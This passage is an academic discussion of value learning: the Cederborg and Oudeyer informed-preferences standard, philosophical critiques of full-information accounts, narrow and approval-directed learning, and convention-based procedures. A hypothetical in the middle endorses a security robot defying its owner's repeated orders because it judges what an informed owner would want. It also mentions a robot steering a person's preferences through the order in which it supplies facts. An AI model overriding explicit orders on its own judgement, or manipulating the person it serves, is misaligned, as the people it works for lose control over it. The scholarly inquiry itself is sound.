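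The learner chooses the classifier for its usefulness, not its accuracy, so even a perfect detector of raised eyebrows would be useless here. The learner also doesn't have to know why a clue works. It might find that demonstrations are more reliable when the teacher checks that teacher and learner are looking at the same object, perhaps because the teacher is trying harder or because the camera gets a better view of the teacher's face.

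Throughout this process, the learner grades the teacher by its own policy. If that policy is wrong, the learner will tune the classifier to the wrong failures. In step six, u* still determined whether the policy was wrong, but step seven has no u* and needs another standard.

### What an informed teacher would want

Cederborg and Oudeyer instead define success by the teacher's *informed preferences*. For any choice the learner faces, they define Σ as everything the teacher doesn't know but would consider relevant if made aware of it. Σ can include facts, concepts, strategies the teacher hasn't thought of, and corrections of misunderstandings. They then imagine a version of the teacher who has acquired all of Σ, and ask how this version would rank the available actions by how good they are for the *actual* teacher. The learner succeeds to the extent that it chooses well by that ranking.

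A teacher may be delighted with a clean flat without knowing that the noise of the cleaning disturbed the neighbours. If the teacher would object on hearing about the noise, it belongs to Σ, and the robot did badly despite the praise. What belongs to Σ depends on what the teacher cares about. Dust under the rug belongs to Σ if the teacher wants a clean flat, but may not if they only want the flat to look clean before guests arrive.

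The definition can also require the learner to disobey. Suppose Steve expects Bill to break into his building and has bought an expensive security robot to film the crime. A masked intruder, much taller than Bill, drives a truck through the door and starts loading the truck. The robot hides, sets off the alarm and sends Steve a video feed. Steve orders it to get a picture of Bill's face, gives it a very low score for hiding, and tells it to move forward. If the robot obeys, the thief will see it and steal it. If Steve would want it to stay hidden once he knew all this, then staying hidden is the right choice despite his orders and the low score.

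In a variant of the story, Steve will find out that the intruder wasn't Bill only if the robot moves. An informed Steve already knows this, so for himself he would care mainly about the price of the robot. The actual Steve may need the information more than he needs the robot. The definition is therefore based on what would be best for the actual teacher, not what the informed one would want for himself.

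Nobody can list everything in Σ. Cederborg and Oudeyer imagine that the robot, by moving forward, would crush a butterfly that would otherwise distract Steve while he was driving the next day and cause a fatal crash. They reply, fairly, that any robot in the real world faces such possibilities, whatever its definition of success, and must make its best guess. They also defend having an untidy standard, because someone must still decide whether a tidy one, such as "minimise dust", is the right standard, and a robot that optimises it has no reason to raise the question.

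Replacing u* with a ranking has a drawback that they don't discuss. A ranking can show that the robot missed the best action, but not how much the teacher lost, so nobody can average the losses over many situations. The robot also needs to know how much is at stake when it is unsure what the teacher wants. For example, whether it should sweep or vacuum can depend on how much each kind of teacher cares which it does. In step one, the robot could take these stakes from its prior, which was correct by assumption. In step seven, there may be no fact about what the stakes are, and the designer has to supply the numbers.

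### Is there a fact about what an informed teacher would want?

Cederborg and Oudeyer call the question of what an informed Steve would want empirical, at least in principle. Philosophers have for decades debated a similar idea, *full-information accounts* of well-being, which hold that what is good for a person is what they would want if fully informed. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) illustrates the appeal of such accounts with a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible and that the marriage would fail. Getting what she wants would not benefit her. But in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that the approach is unworkable.

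A fact may matter only in combination with another. Suppose the robot's motor gives off a tone too high for people to hear, but the neighbour's dog can hear it. A teacher told only about the tone would not care, and neither would one told only about the dog's hearing. If Σ, the set of relevant facts, is built one fact at a time, it contains neither, although learning both might change the teacher's mind. The definition could instead include any fact that would matter to someone who already knew everything else, but then the judge would have to know everything, which Σ was supposed to make unnecessary.

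More information doesn't give the teacher a single set of preferences if those preferences depend on what happens. Bykvist's *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* considers someone who will prefer being single if they marry and being married if they stay single. This person may know everything relevant and still have no stable standard for comparing the two lives. The teacher's informed ranking before the choice does give an answer, but using it lets the present self overrule the future self who has to live with the result.

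In the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?*, the post's author suggests ranking all possible sequences of actions, taking the best, and finding a utility function that makes it optimal. This is meant to avoid doubts about whether people have a "true utility function". Such a function exists if the ranking does, but every sequence is optimal under some utility function, so the construction doesn't help find the ranking. One participant objects that "best" is a normative term that nobody knows how to make checkable.

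One reason Sobel rejects full-information accounts is that they remove human limitations that strongly shape how people value things. Someone who has spent their whole life in one village may love it partly because they have never pictured living anywhere else. A judge who knows every alternative from the inside can't see the village that way. If the judge temporarily forgets the alternatives, they can see the village as the villager does, but they are no longer fully informed when they judge it. If they judge each life from within, they have several verdicts from different standpoints and no neutral standpoint from which to compare them.

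Learning that the intruder isn't Bill would harmlessly correct Steve's belief and leave him the same person. Other information is troubling because it could change what he wants. Cederborg and Oudeyer imagine that he might give up on revenge if he understood how his brain produces the wish for it, or might not want to send anyone to prison if he understood the long-term effects of overcrowding. An informed Steve who no longer wants revenge may tell the robot not to help the actual Steve get it. It is hard to say whether a robot that follows this advice is serving the actual Steve or acting on someone else's values.

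Defenders of informed preferences have two good replies. The first is that Σ contains only what is relevant to the choice at hand, so the judge of a cleaning method needs to know about noise and dust, not what every possible life is like. The second is that the judge decides for the actual teacher, whose needs may differ from the judge's own.

The philosopher Peter Railton's account of a person's good also has an informed self who decides for the actual one. *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires* (Shemmer, 2011) summarises it as the view that something is good for me if my fully informed self, contemplating my situation, would want me to want it. Shemmer finds three of four readings of this inadequate. The informed self can't want me to have a desire that would be irrational for me, and it has to consider how I could rationally acquire any desire it wants me to have. Its reasonable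 recommendations are therefore limited by what it could reliably convey to me. A robot that gives advice faces this difficulty, but a cleaning robot mostly avoids it, because the informed teacher ranks the robot's actions and the actual teacher doesn't have to acquire any new desire.

In the same discussion of ambitious value learning, a participant says his values might well have turned out differently if he had read two influential writers in the opposite order. The post's author agrees that hearing one convincing argument and not another could change a person's considered goals. The participant hopes that, without outside pressure, his most important values would be much the same whatever the order.

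A teacher can learn ten relevant facts in 3,628,800 different orders. If every order leads to the same ranking, nobody has to choose an order. That seems likely for preferences about the noise in the flat, and much less likely for Steve's views on revenge. If different orders lead to different rankings, the teacher has several sets of informed preferences, and the most a robot can do is look for an action that ranks well in all of them. A robot that informs the teacher also chooses the order of the facts, so it can steer the result, like the child in Armstrong and colleagues' example who chooses which parent to ask about a career.

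Informed preferences are therefore a workable standard when the teacher lacks a few facts about a limited task, but a doubtful one when the missing knowledge would change what they care about. Cederborg and Oudeyer similarly treat the visibility of success as a matter of degree, and suggest judging experiments by how visible they make it. A researcher could ask teachers to rate a cleaning, tell them about the noise and the dust, and ask again. The share of ratings that change would show how often ordinary approval differs from informed approval. The second time, the researcher has to ask what the robot should have done for them *before* they knew, because being told changes what they need.

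### Settling for a smaller target

Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* describes two extremes of a system that "learns what I want". An ambitious learner learns someone's preferences about the very long term, and could keep pursuing them after the person's death. A narrow learner learns the smaller goals the person is pursuing now, such as scheduling an appointment.

Paul Christiano, who drew this distinction, thinks narrow learning could achieve more than it seems to. People's current goals include staying in control of their machines, gaining resources and working out what they want. A learner that helped with these would leave the hard questions to its users, and could keep consulting them as circumstances changed. It would have to track changes in their goals, because a system fixed on today's goals might keep filling in job applications after its user had lost interest in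 the job.

*What is narrow value learning?* defines narrow value learning as producing the behaviour people want in some domain, without expecting the system to cope with new circumstances. Domains range from someone's taste in food to their life goals. The method can still exceed human ability, because people can often judge a performance they couldn't give themselves. A comment on the post explains why inferring a goal can work better than imitation even in a narrow domain. Suppose a person does one of two things, each half the time, and the system can do only one of them well. An imitator still tries both and does badly half the time, whereas a system that infers a reward can always choose the one it does well.

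Narrow learning supports no claims about situations outside its domain, but its success is fairly easy to measure. Laidlaw and colleagues could count correct blocks in Minecraft because each house had a blueprint, and they also compared participants' ratings of the assistant with ratings of an expert human. Household tasks rarely come with such an exact specification, but people can still compare a household assistant with a human helper in the same way.

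An *approval-directed* learner takes whichever action its overseer would rate most highly. The overseer judges one action at a time, so nobody has to define a good outcome. *What is narrow value learning?* classifies this as narrow learning, although a commenter points out that Christiano's definition excludes it. However, the learner can't use a plan whose merits the overseer fails to see, and it repeats the overseer's mistakes. Researchers can measure those mistakes by having people with more time and information rate a sample of the actions again. Where the right answers are known, researchers can count errors directly, as Wen and colleagues did.

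A third option is to trust a process of **reflection**. Christiano suggests defining something as valuable to the extent that a person would judge it so after long deliberation, perhaps with help from advisers and software. A participant in the discussion below *What is ambitious value learning?* proposes that the learner first find out how people want to live while they work out their values, and then learn their values only from lives of that kind. The post's author replies that this assumes people could be mistaken about everything except how they want their lives to go. The participant concedes that he is probably mistaken about that too, and says he wants to be free from manipulation only because he doesn't know how to let an AI argue with him safely.

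This approach gives up a definite answer now in exchange for a better one later. For modest questions, researchers could record the learner's prediction, let people deliberate for a few weeks, and compare the prediction with what they conclude. Researchers could also give similar people different advisers and see whether those people's conclusions converge. Neither test would cover the very long deliberations that the most ambitious versions of the approach rely on.

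### Methods that need no true values

Some researchers have proposed procedures that don't assume there are correct values to find. Louis Narens and Brian Skyrms start from the difficulty of comparing one person's happiness with another's. Alice and Bob both want the last cookie, and each estimates how much is at stake for Alice relative to Bob:

k = (Alice's best outcome − Alice's worst) / (Bob's best outcome − Bob's worst)

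Suppose Alice puts k at 2 and Bob puts it at 0.5. They take turns moving towards each other's figure until they agree. Alice gets the cookie if they meet at 1.2, and Bob gets it if they meet at 0.8. Narens and Skyrms treat the result as a *convention* that could have been different, not as the discovery of a fact. A learner could succeed by predicting the settlement, and observers could check whether the parties accept it and keep to it. But a stable settlement can still be bad. For example, two people may both be satisfied with an agreement to rob a bank.

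The philosopher Richard Pettigrew applies a similar idea to one person whose values change. The person's past, present and future selves each evaluate the options, and the decision depends on a weighted average. Suppose someone is deciding how much of their income to save for retirement:

| Option | Future self | Present self | Past self | Average with equal weights | Average with half the weight on the future self |
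|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15 per cent | 10 | 6 | 3 | 6.3 | **7.25** |
| Save 10 per cent | 4 | 9 | 7 | **6.7** | 6 |

The result depends on how much weight each past, present and future self gets, and Pettigrew offers considerations for setting the weights but no formula. Past selves count for more if they made sacrifices for their goals, and future selves count for more if they share many of the present self's beliefs, hopes and values. A distant future self may therefore get little weight in decisions about the savings it will live on. The method also gives some weight to future values that the present self would find appalling, and a learner that can influence those values can influence the average. Researchers could test this by recording a learner's predictions of how people will rate a decision and asking those people again years later.

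Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, proposes a procedure that can always revise its own standards. It uses *quantilizers*, which pick at random from the best few per cent of options rather than the single best, and so are less likely to exploit an error in the scoring. People first specify several collections of systems that they expect to behave well on a task, and a way to score the systems in each. The procedure keeps the top scorers in each collection. It then draws one system from each of two collections, uses one to propose a new collection and the other to score it, and again keeps the top scorers. It repeats this until the collections stop changing.

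No round is final, because people can always add another. The procedure has no outside check on where it ends up. It relies on each round of judges being at least as good as the last, and on people having chosen reasonable systems at the start. Researchers can observe whether the collections have stopped changing, but they could also stop changing if the people who set up the procedure had poor judgement. Someone would still have to judge whether the surviving systems behave well.
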